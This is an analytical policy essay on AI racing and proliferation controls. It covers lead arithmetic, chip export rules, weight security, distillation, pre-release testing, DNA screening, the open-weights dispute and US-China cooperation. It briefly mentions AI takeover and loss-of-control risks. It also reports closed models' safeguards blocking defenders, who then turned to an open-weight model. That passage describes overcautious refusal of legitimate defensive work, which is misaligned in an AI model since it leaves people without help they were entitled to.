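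The evidence clearly indicates that criminals and terrorists copy or use AI that others have made. They depend on published weights a few months behind the frontier, or on ordinary accounts that give them the latest public models. Boko Haram's technicians paid for the leading companies' chatbots, so faster progress at the frontier would have given them better help as soon as the companies released the new models. Defenders get a head start on such users only when a company holds a model back from the public.

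The evidence on large developers is mixed. Anthropic says that Chinese laboratories have excellent researchers but stay close to American ones through distillation and restricted American chips. The steady lag of recent years fits that account, but it would also fit two groups that do independent research and advance at the same rate. A better test would be whether the lag grows when American companies get better at blocking distillation.

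If Anthropic is right about how these developers keep up, its paper gives little support for going faster. The policies it proposes are mostly meant to stop rivals from copying models and obtaining chips, which would lengthen the lead however fast the leading developers go. A company that only wanted an excuse to go faster would have had a better one if it claimed that its rivals could keep up without copying models or obtaining more chips.

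### How much slowing can a lead pay for?

Leaders that slow down use up their lead. If capability is measured in months of full-speed progress, leaders with a 12-month lead start at 12 and their rivals at 0. If the leaders then go at half speed while the rivals go at full speed, after t months the leaders are at 12 + t/2 and the rivals are at t. These are equal when t is 24, so the 12-month lead lasts 24 months.

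More generally, a lead of L months lasts L / (1 − v) months if the leaders go at a fraction v of full speed. Rivals that copy lose some speed when the leaders slow down. If a share s of their progress comes from copying, the lead lasts L / ((1 − s)(1 − v)) months. For a 12-month lead this gives:

| Leaders' speed | No copying | Half of progress copied | All progress copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete stop | 12 months | 24 months | Rivals never get ahead |
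| Half speed | 24 months | 48 months | Rivals never get ahead |
| Three-quarter speed | 48 months | 96 months | Rivals never get ahead |

The figures for half copying are somewhat too high, because rivals keep benefiting for a while from work the leaders did before slowing down. Pure copiers can catch up if the leaders stop completely, but they can't overtake them.

Leaders who go slower lose their lead sooner, but the lead allows the same total delay. At half speed, they reach level 24 after 24 months, instead of the 12 they would need at full speed. At three-quarter speed, they reach level 48 after 48 months instead of 36. A 12-month lead over rivals that don't copy therefore allows 12 months of delay, however the leaders use it. If half of the rivals' progress comes from copying, it allows up to 24.

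This is a serious limit for anyone who thinks safety will take a long time. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) thinks it would take many years of slowdown to make the risk very small, far longer than the American lead over China. Even the 24 months Anthropic hopes for would be far too short. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and seek an agreement with China. If that fails and China is determined to race, he wants the United States to go as slowly as it can without losing.

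Smaller measures fit within a lead of several months. Amodei has proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before companies may use a much more capable new model to improve later ones. Lifland estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Anthropic has committed to a 14-day wait as an experiment. Lifland estimates that this would delay the first milestone by about two weeks and the second by about four if it continued throughout. These estimates are very uncertain, but they suggest that a careful leader can do something useful without first extending its lead.

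A leader could also pause briefly to see who follows. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends a pause in which a company moves its researchers to alignment and products, then resumes training if nobody else pauses. A three-month pause would shorten the company's lead by at most three months and provide some evidence about which rivals are careful developers under pressure. Irving admits that companies seldom act on evidence as ambiguous as a rival's response to a pause, so they might struggle to decide when to resume.

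### Amodei's race to the top

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei calls Anthropic's strategy a "Race to the Top", in which the company tries to adopt good practices that other companies then feel pressure to copy. He says the aim is not to finish safe AI before others finish unsafe AI, though Anthropic's position can look like the argument that a careful company must outrun careless ones.

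His main example is recruitment. When someone joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few recruits have done so, those companies become much more interested in the practice.

Amodei admits that although the strategy works better for the leading company, "being ahead also accelerates the field". He still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. But he wants developers to slow down enough to get through the most dangerous period safely. So he shares Aschenbrenner's fear of who might win but doesn't agree that the answer is to go as fast as possible.

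Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, is not convinced that the race to the top can be separated from the race to superintelligence. In his view, Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to race to the top, and its example encourages others to do both. He thinks even the best current safety practices are badly inadequate, so spreading them does little to make up for a faster race. And since Amodei concedes that the strategy still works to some extent from second place, Mowshowitz sees less need for Anthropic to lead.

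His argument is stronger here, at least about Anthropic's effect on its rivals. A company's reasons for building the best model make no difference to competitors who have to match it, or to criminals who will eventually use copies. Amodei's denial does matter for what Anthropic might do later. A company that believed it had to stay ahead of unsafe developers could never slow down while one was close behind, whereas Anthropic has already accepted a short delay on its own.

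### Is racing self-defeating?

Several writers accept that the stakes are as high as Aschenbrenner says but reject his conclusion. Katzke and Futerman argue that his assumptions make a race extremely dangerous even for the winner. For superintelligence to give one country a decisive military advantage, it would have to improve very suddenly and overcome other countries' nuclear deterrents. A rival that saw this coming would have reason to attack data centres before the project was finished. People are also most likely to lose control of AI when it improves suddenly. If the project succeeded, whoever controlled the AI would have enough power to end democracy at home.

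They conclude that informed, rational governments are in what they call a trust dilemma, which is the stag hunt under another name.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that actors are informed. A government might believe that superintelligence brings enormous power but that losing control of it is science fiction. It would then race whatever anyone else did, and a better verification system would only confirm that it was racing. The argument may also not apply to someone who wants a moderate lead rather than total dominance. Katzke and Futerman agree that a country can pursue a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence.

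Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, add that catastrophe could come in several largely independent ways, including an AI takeover, misuse by whoever controls the AI, and a war to stop a rival from getting it. Solving one of these problems would leave the others. They also doubt that the first country to reach AGI could dominate the rest, so they see less value in winning.

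They concede that racing may be justified if the opponent is certain to race. They consider such certainty implausible, partly because a country can influence its opponent through deterrence and offers of cooperation. This is a good reply for ordinary governments but a poor one for a developer that gives safety no weight, because such a developer would see no value in an offer to be careful together. Threats might still work, since it may care very much about losing its chips or its customers even if it is indifferent to disaster.

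Supporters of speed also argue, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe, that researchers may need powerful models to learn how to align powerful models, and may soon need AI to do much of the alignment research. If so, slowing AI development would also slow safety research. This is a reason to move quickly until models are good enough to study, but it doesn't show that developers should keep moving quickly afterwards. A company that stops improving its best model can still study it, and can devote more of its computing power to that work.

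*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) argues that countries shouldn't give up safety rules to get ahead. Abiri argues that the lead won't last, since the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. He adds that good regulation often helps innovation, and that without rules dangerous capabilities spread to everyone, including people who want biological weapons.

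The falling gap is weaker evidence than it looks, because scores get closer together as they approach the maximum. If one model scores 70% on a test and its rival 61%, and a year later they score 95% and 93%, the gap has fallen from nine points to two, but the rival may be as many months behind as before. Later measurements in months show that the lag has neither disappeared nor grown much. A short lead could also be enough if, as Aschenbrenner expects, AI began to improve itself so quickly that a few months decided the outcome.

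Abiri's argument about how models spread is much stronger, and it applies best to the actors that supporters of speed most often cite. A government might gain something lasting from a six-month lead over another government, but it gains very little from such a lead over terrorists if they then get the same model and the government has dropped the rules that would have made it harder to misuse.

### The rival who wasn't racing

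All the arguments for speed become more persuasive when the rival seems close, and people in a race have often misjudged how close the rival was. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, model competitors who may or may not know each other's capabilities. They find that revealing capabilities can calm a competitor who had overestimated its rival, but can also make a race more dangerous by showing that the two are nearly level.

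The race model of Armstrong and colleagues illustrates how much risk a leader can add by overestimating its rival. Against a reckless rival, a leader wins only if its safety level is no higher than its lead. Suppose its true lead is 0.8 but it thinks the lead is only 0.3. It chooses a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70% risk of disaster, when it could have won with a risk of 20%. Underestimating the rival can be even worse. If the leader thinks its lead is 0.9 and chooses a safety level of 0.9, it loses to a rival that takes no precautions, and disaster is certain.

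The best-known case of overestimating a rival in a technology race is the German atomic bomb program. Scientists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and Germany had some of the world's best physicists, so it was reasonable to fear that Hitler would get a bomb first. Leo Szilard drafted a letter warning President Roosevelt of this danger, which Albert Einstein signed in August 1939. The same fear motivated many of the scientists who later joined the Manhattan Project. But by 1942 the German army had concluded that a bomb would not be ready in time to affect the war. It gave up control of the research, and German physicists never built a working reactor.

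A race that begins out of fear of a rival can continue after the rival turns out not to be racing. In November 1944 an American intelligence mission found papers in Strasbourg showing how far behind the Germans were in building an atomic bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project soon afterwards, because he had joined out of fear that Germany would build one first. Almost everyone else stayed, and the United States tested its first bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered.

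The Americans then made the opposite mistake and underestimated the Soviet Union. The CIA thought the most likely date for a Soviet bomb was mid-1953, but the Soviets tested their first in August 1949. Soviet scientists could have built a bomb without help, but they copied the American plutonium design, which spies had given them. Many historians think this saved them a year or two. By moving fast, the Americans had beaten a German programme that was barely progressing, and had also produced a design for the Soviets to copy.

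## Do they justify controls on who gets AI?

Soviet spies copied the design of the American bomb, but the Soviet Union still needed years to make the plutonium for its own. A terrorist who copies an AI model needs only enough computers to run it. Many people who worry about this want proliferation controls, which limit who can obtain powerful AI, the chips to train it or the weights to run it.

### Denying the means

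Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang make the best-known case for controls on who gets AI in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They think governments can deter each other, because a country that tried to dominate the world with AI could expect its rivals to sabotage its data centres. Threats work less well on terrorist groups and small pariah states, which are harder to predict. If governments can't deter these actors, they have to limit their capabilities.

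Great powers have long controlled who gets uranium, the ingredients of chemical weapons, and dangerous pathogens, even when they were enemies. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States helped secure Russia's uranium and chemical weapons, because neither country wanted terrorists to get them. Hendrycks and his co-authors want governments to treat AI chips like enriched uranium and to guard model weights like weapon designs. They also want AI companies to screen users much as DNA companies screen orders for known pathogens.

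The comparison fits chips best because few companies can make advanced ones, inspectors can count them, and they can't be downloaded. The number of chips a group has also limits how many copies of a model it can run at once, which matters if the group wants to attack thousands of companies.

The comparison with uranium suits model weights much less well. Someone who steals a model's weights has most of what he needs, while someone who steals a bomb design still has to get the uranium. Police may recover stolen uranium, but nobody can recover weights once strangers have copied them. *Superintelligence Strategy* accepts this, and suggests that publishing the weights of a model that could help make weapons of mass destruction may be worse than losing them to a rival superpower.

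Even the comparison between chips and uranium gets weaker over time. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, imagines that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. International inspectors treat 25 kilograms of uranium-235 as roughly enough for one bomb. One estimate suggests that the computing needed for a given AI capability falls sixfold a year. At that rate, the 25 kilograms would shrink to about 4 kilograms after one year and about 120 grams after three. Inspectors would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium.

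Toner therefore distinguishes controls on the frontier from controls on a fixed capability. The best model in the world will probably always need a great many chips, but a terrorist needs only a model that is good enough for one task, and such a model gets cheaper every year. *Superintelligence Strategy* reports a correlation of over 95% between models' computing power and their performance. This doesn't refute Toner's point, because computing power can predict which of today's models are best even while the cost of matching any one of them falls.

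The main controls also work on different people:

| Control | Whom it hinders most | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Chip export controls and location checks | Large developers abroad | Running a downloaded model |
| Customer checks by cloud companies | Anyone who rents computers | Private hardware, stolen accounts |
| Security for weights | Spies, thieves and leakers | Models that developers publish |
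| Action against distillation | Developers that copy the leaders | Independent research |
| Testing before release | Anyone who relies on public models | Developers in countries without testing |
| Screening of DNA orders | Would-be makers of biological weapons | Hacking and ordinary bombs |

### Chips

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but has not tightened the restrictions steadily. In 2026 it eased some of them, including those on Nvidia's H200, according to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*. In November it closed a large gap by restricting remote access to the chips. The Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls said the new rule should stop companies from getting around the restrictions by renting chips in other countries (BIS, 2026).

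The rule took effect on 19 November. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies based in China or other countries under American arms embargoes. Most shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand also need a licence, because chips sent there might end up in China.

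"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. An Nvidia H100 has about 15,800 units, so the limit is about 760 of these chips. If 1,900 H100s could train Kimi K2.5 in three months, as estimated earlier, 760 could do it in seven or eight. The rule therefore hinders a Chinese developer that wants to reach the frontier quickly, but a gang that rents a few dozen chips to run a finished model is far below the limit. The rule also does not apply to most gangs, because it covers companies from particular countries.

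Chips have probably reached China despite the controls. In November House Democrats asked for records of an investigation into chip diversion involving Nvidia, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). The investigation doesn't prove that chips were diverted, but Amodei, who wants stricter controls, calls smuggling "rampant". China can also make some chips itself. Z.ai trained its GLM-5 model entirely on chips from the Chinese company Huawei, according to AI Central's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means*.

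The United States reportedly licensed sales of the H200 chip to some Chinese firms, but no chips were reported to have arrived, because Beijing restricted purchases (CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*). Beijing may prefer to build its own chip industry, in which case export controls could slow Chinese developers now but make China less dependent on American chips later.

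It is hard to say whether the controls work, partly because there has been "very little clarity and very little agreement" about their goal, as Toner told the interviewer Robert Wiblin. She thinks they can't stop someone from putting eight chips in a basement, but could limit how many players can train frontier models. That could reduce the harm from a reckless developer by keeping it behind the leaders. But export controls depend on a developer's country, so they slow a careful Chinese company as much as a reckless one, and do nothing about a reckless American one.

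Location checks would make smuggling harder. A chip can answer signals from computers at known places, and the delay limits how far away it can be. If the answer arrives within 2 milliseconds, the chip is at most 300 kilometres away, because no signal travels faster than light. A smuggler can make the chip look farther away by delaying the answer, but can't make it look closer. Hendrycks and his co-authors think this method could identify the country a chip is in, and that a chip could switch itself off if it entered a country where it isn't allowed.

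The Chip Security Act, which was still before Congress in early December 2026, would require a way to check where exported chips are. The American chip industry's trade association called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia belongs to that association, but Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, said Nvidia's staff had told him privately that of course they could check chips' locations. Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

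The bill does not require signals, so a company could comply with "periodic" inspections instead. Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that a smuggler who knows when an inspection is due can return the chips beforehand. On 3 December the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, backed a group of chip bills that committee members wanted to add to the annual defence bill (Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026)).

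### Customers, thieves and copiers

Customer checks come closer to reaching people who only use AI. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify their foreign customers' identities and report when those customers train very large models. Two years later it had not adopted the rule. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes that AI companies check their own users too, so that a virologist with a good reason could get help that a new anonymous account could not. A company that knew its users could also keep banned users from returning.

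Banks have checked their customers for decades, and criminals still launder money through front companies and other people's accounts. The thieves who stole cloud passwords to run AI models would have passed an identity check because they were using their victims' accounts. Checks do make crime more expensive and leave a trail for the police. But running a model takes so few chips that checks would have to cover very small customers to catch a gang, and that would burden millions of honest ones.

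It is easier to protect a model's weights than to get them back. The European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to secure them since August 2025. California requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights. The United States has moved the other way on exports. The November chip rule formally abolished an export category for model weights, which the government had created in January 2025 but never enforced.

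Hendrycks and his co-authors want security that can stop terrorists and disloyal employees, but they consider it implausible to stop the world's best spies. A company that tried might have to dismiss many of its foreign researchers and move everyone else to an isolated site. The lower target is sensible if terrorists are the main worry, although it assumes that a government that steals a model will keep it secret. The leaks of Meta's and Mistral's models suggest that insiders need at least as much attention as hackers.

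Distillation is harder to stop because it looks like ordinary use. The accounts that Anthropic blamed for copying its models averaged about 670 exchanges each, which a busy programmer could easily reach. Companies therefore have to find connections between accounts, which is easier if they share information. A White House memorandum on "adversarial distillation", described by Fudan University, calls for government agencies and AI companies to share more intelligence and coordinate their defences. The memorandum is not a law, so companies still depend mainly on their terms of service and general fraud laws.

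### Testing before release

A developer can repair or withdraw a closed model that turns out to be dangerous, but it cannot recall an open-weight model, so it has to find the dangers before release. Testers of an open-weight model also have to check what it can do after somebody removes its safeguards, because a model that refuses to help with a pathogen may still be very dangerous if it is capable of helping.

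The American and British officials who tested Kimi K3 could warn people about its weak safeguards, but they had no authority over the Chinese company that wanted to publish the model. The EU's AI Act requires developers to evaluate the most powerful general-purpose models, including open-weight ones, for serious risks. US states such as California and New York require developers to disclose their safety procedures, but Amodei was still calling for mandatory testing in July 2026.

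In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares the system he wants to aviation safety. Qualified outsiders would test each powerful model for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could then block the model's release. He also wants safeguards against political favouritism. Lawfare warns that an approval process with obscure rules and uncertain legal authority may reward good relations with the government as much as safety.

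Amodei would apply the tests above a threshold of computing power, which has the problem Toner describes. The EU presumes that a model needs extra scrutiny if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Kimi K2.5 performed nearly as well as GPT-5, but its training took an estimated 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, so the presumption would not cover it. The European Commission can designate models below the threshold. But if efficiency improves sixfold a year, a capability that needs 10²⁵ operations today will need 1.7 × 10²⁴ next year. A threshold based on what models can do would last longer, though somebody would have to test a model to find out whether the law required testing it.

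### The step before the weapon

DNA screening works even if every dangerous model is already public, because anyone building a virus from a design still needs physical DNA. Most people order it from specialised companies, which can check both the sequence and the customer. Both sides of the argument favour screening. Toner includes it among her defensive measures, and Hendrycks and his co-authors treat it as an example for AI companies to follow.

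Screening has worked badly in practice. When researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, 36 sent them. In 2025 Microsoft researchers reported that AI could redesign toxins so that screening software missed many of them. The software's makers improved it, but it still missed a small share.

The law is also weak. A 2024 American framework told scientists with federal research money to buy synthetic DNA only from companies that screen orders. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to replace it within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. At the start of 2026 no American law required the companies to screen. The gap is strange because screening hinders a bioterrorist whichever AI model he uses, puts little burden on honest customers, and does not depend on stopping people from copying AI models.

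### Buying time

Toner accepts that AI may help terrorists do catastrophic harm, but she thinks trying to keep a dangerous capability from them indefinitely is a mistake. She calls the time between the first model with a capability and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". During this time, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. They can build better AI tools for finding software bugs, and they can also take steps that don't use AI, such as stockpiling masks or planning how to restart an economy after a major cyberattack.

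Suppose terrorists get a capability after six months, but defenders need 24 months to prepare for it. Defenders are then exposed for 18 months. If the risk of a catastrophe during that time is 10% a year, the total risk is about 15%. A control that delays terrorists by another six months shortens the exposure to 12 months and lowers the total risk to 10%. But if nobody prepares, the delay only moves the danger to a later date. And if defenders need only three months, as they might for a simple software fix, they don't need the extra delay.

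Bernardi and colleagues make a similar case for reducing the harm from capabilities that have already spread, which they call societal adaptation. They describe ways to avoid harmful use, defend against it and remedy its effects. For example, a country worried about attacks on hospitals could punish the attackers, repair the hospitals' software and keep backups of patient records. They think that controlling the spread of AI becomes less feasible as more developers appear, and that it also blocks good uses. But they still recommend adaptation as a complement to controls.

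The International Center for Law & Economics expects AI security to end up resembling fraud prevention more than nuclear non-proliferation. This is plausible for hacking, since banks lose money to fraud every year and keep operating, and a company that survives one break-in can defend itself better against the next. The comparison is much less reassuring for pandemics, because society may not survive the first failure well enough to learn from it.

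Toner disagrees with supporters of controls less than it seems. She favours delaying open releases and watching closely for dangerous capabilities. She says that when she presses people who call for non-proliferation, many turn out to want a delay of only a year or two. She also warns that adaptation may fail if AI advances very fast, and she does not rely on it against AI that escapes human control. The remaining dispute is about how governments should divide their spending between lengthening the delay and using it to adapt. They have done far too little to adapt.

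### The fight over open weights

In July 2026 this became a public dispute. According to reports that Amodei cited, some American officials were considering a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July, technology companies defended open weights in an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Nvidia, Meta and Palantir signed it, and the number of signatory companies eventually reached 235, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). Google and OpenAI also signed, although they sell mostly closed models, but Anthropic did not (Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026)).

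The letter argues that closed models aren't inherently safe, because criminals can break into them and outsiders may not notice when they fail. It also says broad access helps defenders more than attackers. The best evidence for this came from Hugging Face, whose staff tried to use closed American models to defend against the attack by OpenAI's models. The closed models' safeguards blocked them, so they turned to a Chinese open-weight model, as the company's chief executive, Clement Delangue, told the UN Security Council (Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). A company could also solve this problem by giving verified defenders fuller access to a closed model, but Hugging Face needed help immediately.

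In a statement Anthropic published a few days after the letter, Amodei replied that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and that those without dangerous capabilities are a public good. A ban on their use by American businesses would protect American AI companies from competition but would hardly affect terrorists, because it probably wouldn't apply to them. This is a strong objection to the ban that officials were reportedly considering.

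Amodei also wanted to keep powerful chips out of China, act against large-scale distillation, and test all sufficiently capable models before release, whether open or closed. He doubted that broad access would always favour defenders. In biology, a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while a defence could take years even in the best case. The testing would have to be global and include China. He thought this might be possible because China is also vulnerable to biological weapons.

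Amodei's position is more coherent than his critics allow, but less favorable to open weights than it sounds. If tests show that a model could help someone make a pandemic virus, a company can release a closed version with safeguards, but it can't rely on safeguards in an open-weight version that anyone can alter. The testers would have to block the open-weight release unless the developer could remove the dangerous ability from the model. Amodei mentions research into training methods that might make open models safer. If those methods fail, mandatory testing could become a ban on the strongest open-weight models, though one based on evidence about each model.

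### Who gains from controls?

Companies on both sides have money at stake. Anthropic sells closed models and would benefit if cheap open ones disappeared. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, and Microsoft rents out computers to run them. These interests are a reason to check the companies' claims, but they don't justify ignoring their arguments.

Testing adds proportionally more to a small developer's costs than to a large one's. Suppose a full set of tests costs $5 million. That adds 5% to the cost of a $100 million training run, but more than 60% to the $8 million of computing that Kimi K2.5 would have taken. Roytburg points out that only a few rich companies could easily meet the safety regime that Anthropic and OpenAI want. An exemption for less capable models, which Amodei supports, would protect professors and start-ups. It wouldn't help a small company good enough to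 compete with the leaders, which is the kind they have most reason to fear. A government could pay for the tests, which would reduce both the burden on small companies and the suspicion that the leaders want the rules to hold back competitors.

Controls reduce the number of people who can misuse a model, but the deeper worry is that they make the remaining few more powerful. Delangue told the Security Council that control of AI by a few companies and countries is a bigger risk than powerful AI itself. A government that decides who may publish models could also use that power against its critics. The Knight First Amendment Institute says that nuclear non-proliferation took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and was enforceable only because bombs need enriched uranium.

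These drawbacks are smallest for controls aimed at a specific danger. A company gains little power over anyone by screening DNA orders, far less than a government gains by tracking every computer. Testing is also easier to justify if the law names a few catastrophic abilities than if officials can block whatever they dislike.

### Can a common enemy unite rivals?

No single country can do all of this, because terrorists can use models from anywhere. Researchers from the United States and China discuss the problem in Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*. Kyle Chan, one of the American contributors, warns of "safety arbitrage", in which malicious actors look for the least restrictive model in either country. He suggests common safety guidelines, shared information about people who try to misuse AI, and an emergency line, which could prevent a war if terrorists attacked one country and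 made the other look responsible.

Enemies have worked together in this way before. The United States and the Soviet Union drafted the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty during the Cold War. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five countries that already had them promised to work towards disarmament. In 1963 President Kennedy feared there might be 15 to 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s. Today there are nine. The treaty looks like a partial success, though Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* considers it a failure because it didn't stop the spread of nuclear weapons. American promises to defend allies also helped limit the spread.

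Controls that only partly succeed would be worth much less for AI weights than for nuclear weapons. A tenth country can get a bomb without terrorists getting one, but once a single developer publishes a dangerous model, anyone can download it.

The treaty was also about governments. The UN Security Council dealt with terrorists directly in Resolution 1540, which it adopted unanimously in 2004 after investigators exposed a network run by the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan that had sold nuclear technology to several countries. The resolution requires every government to outlaw attempts by non-state actors to make or acquire nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and forbids governments to help them. It already covers a terrorist who uses AI to make such a weapon, but doesn't clearly cover a company that publishes a model which could help him. It relies on governments to pass and enforce their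 own laws, and its committee collects reports but can't punish anyone.

The United States and China took several steps towards cooperation on AI in 2026. In May, their presidents agreed to start a government dialogue on AI (Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*). In September, they agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, which both governments confirmed in statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). In November, they agreed on "minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). They also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

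These are modest steps. An incident channel helps after something has gone wrong, but it doesn't stop developers in either country from publishing a dangerous model. Trump told the UN in September that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, and he still rejected global regulation in November, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Even so, two governments that deeply distrust each other have started to talk about the subject regularly, which they failed to do after a first meeting in 2024.

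### Free riders, sponsors and cartels

A simple example shows why a shared threat might help. Suppose the United States and China each decide whether to stop developers from publishing models that could help make a pathogen. A country loses 2 by acting. If either allows publication, terrorists use the published model, and each country can expect to lose 10. A country therefore loses 2 if both act, 10 if it does nothing, and 12 if it acts alone. This is another stag hunt, but an easier one, because acting is worthwhile if the chance that the other country will also act is above 20%, far below the two thirds needed in the earlier example of a pause.

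Neither country can free-ride here, because a country that does nothing gets no protection from the other's controls. Free riding is a problem when one country's efforts protect both, as when it tracks down terrorists or develops a vaccine. If such an effort costs a country 2 and saves each country 1.5, neither will act alone, though both would gain if both acted. Governments can deal with this by sharing the costs.

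Additional countries pose a more serious problem. If developers in nine other countries could publish such a model, and each country was independently 80% likely to enforce the rules, the chance that all nine would enforce them would be only 13%. Each country would then do better not to enforce them. Zheng Lefeng, a Chinese contributor to the Brookings collection, therefore treats an agreement between the two leading powers as necessary but far from sufficient.

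Some governments also support groups that others fear. In the 1980s the United States gave Afghan fighters Stinger anti-aircraft missiles, and it later spent millions of dollars trying to buy them back. A government couldn't recover an AI model this way once it had been copied. State sponsorship is especially common in hacking, where a government can choose its victims and deny responsibility. North Korea, for example, would have little interest in a rule against stealing cryptocurrency. But a contagious pathogen may spread back to the country that sponsored its release, so even rivals that constantly hack each other have reason to keep it from terrorists. Amodei told the Security Council that countries should start with small agreements of this kind, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons.

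Other countries may suspect that the leaders are forming a cartel. India refused to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty partly because it let five countries keep their bombs and forbade everyone else to build any. Pakistan's foreign minister made a similar complaint about AI at the Security Council in September 2026, warning that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology". American policy gives critics some grounds for that suspicion. In November the United States and eight partners agreed to protect AI technologies and supply networks from risks involving China, according to EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026).

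The Non-Proliferation Treaty offered peaceful nuclear technology to countries that agreed not to build nuclear weapons, and a similar offer could make AI controls easier to accept. Rich countries could give others cheap access to safe models and help them defend their hospitals and power grids. Qi Haotian, another Chinese contributor to the Brookings collection, wants cooperation to build up poorer countries' capacity instead of excluding them.

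China would need an even better offer. The treaty left the American and Soviet arsenals alone, so neither superpower had to fall behind the other to keep bombs from third parties. But Amodei asks China to join a global testing system while the United States denies it chips to keep it behind. Open-weight models are also one of China's main ways of winning customers and friends abroad, so a rule against publishing the most dangerous ones would hurt China more than the United States. An agreement limited to biological weapons would be easier to reach, because China would have to give up very little and could reasonably believe that it was not the target.
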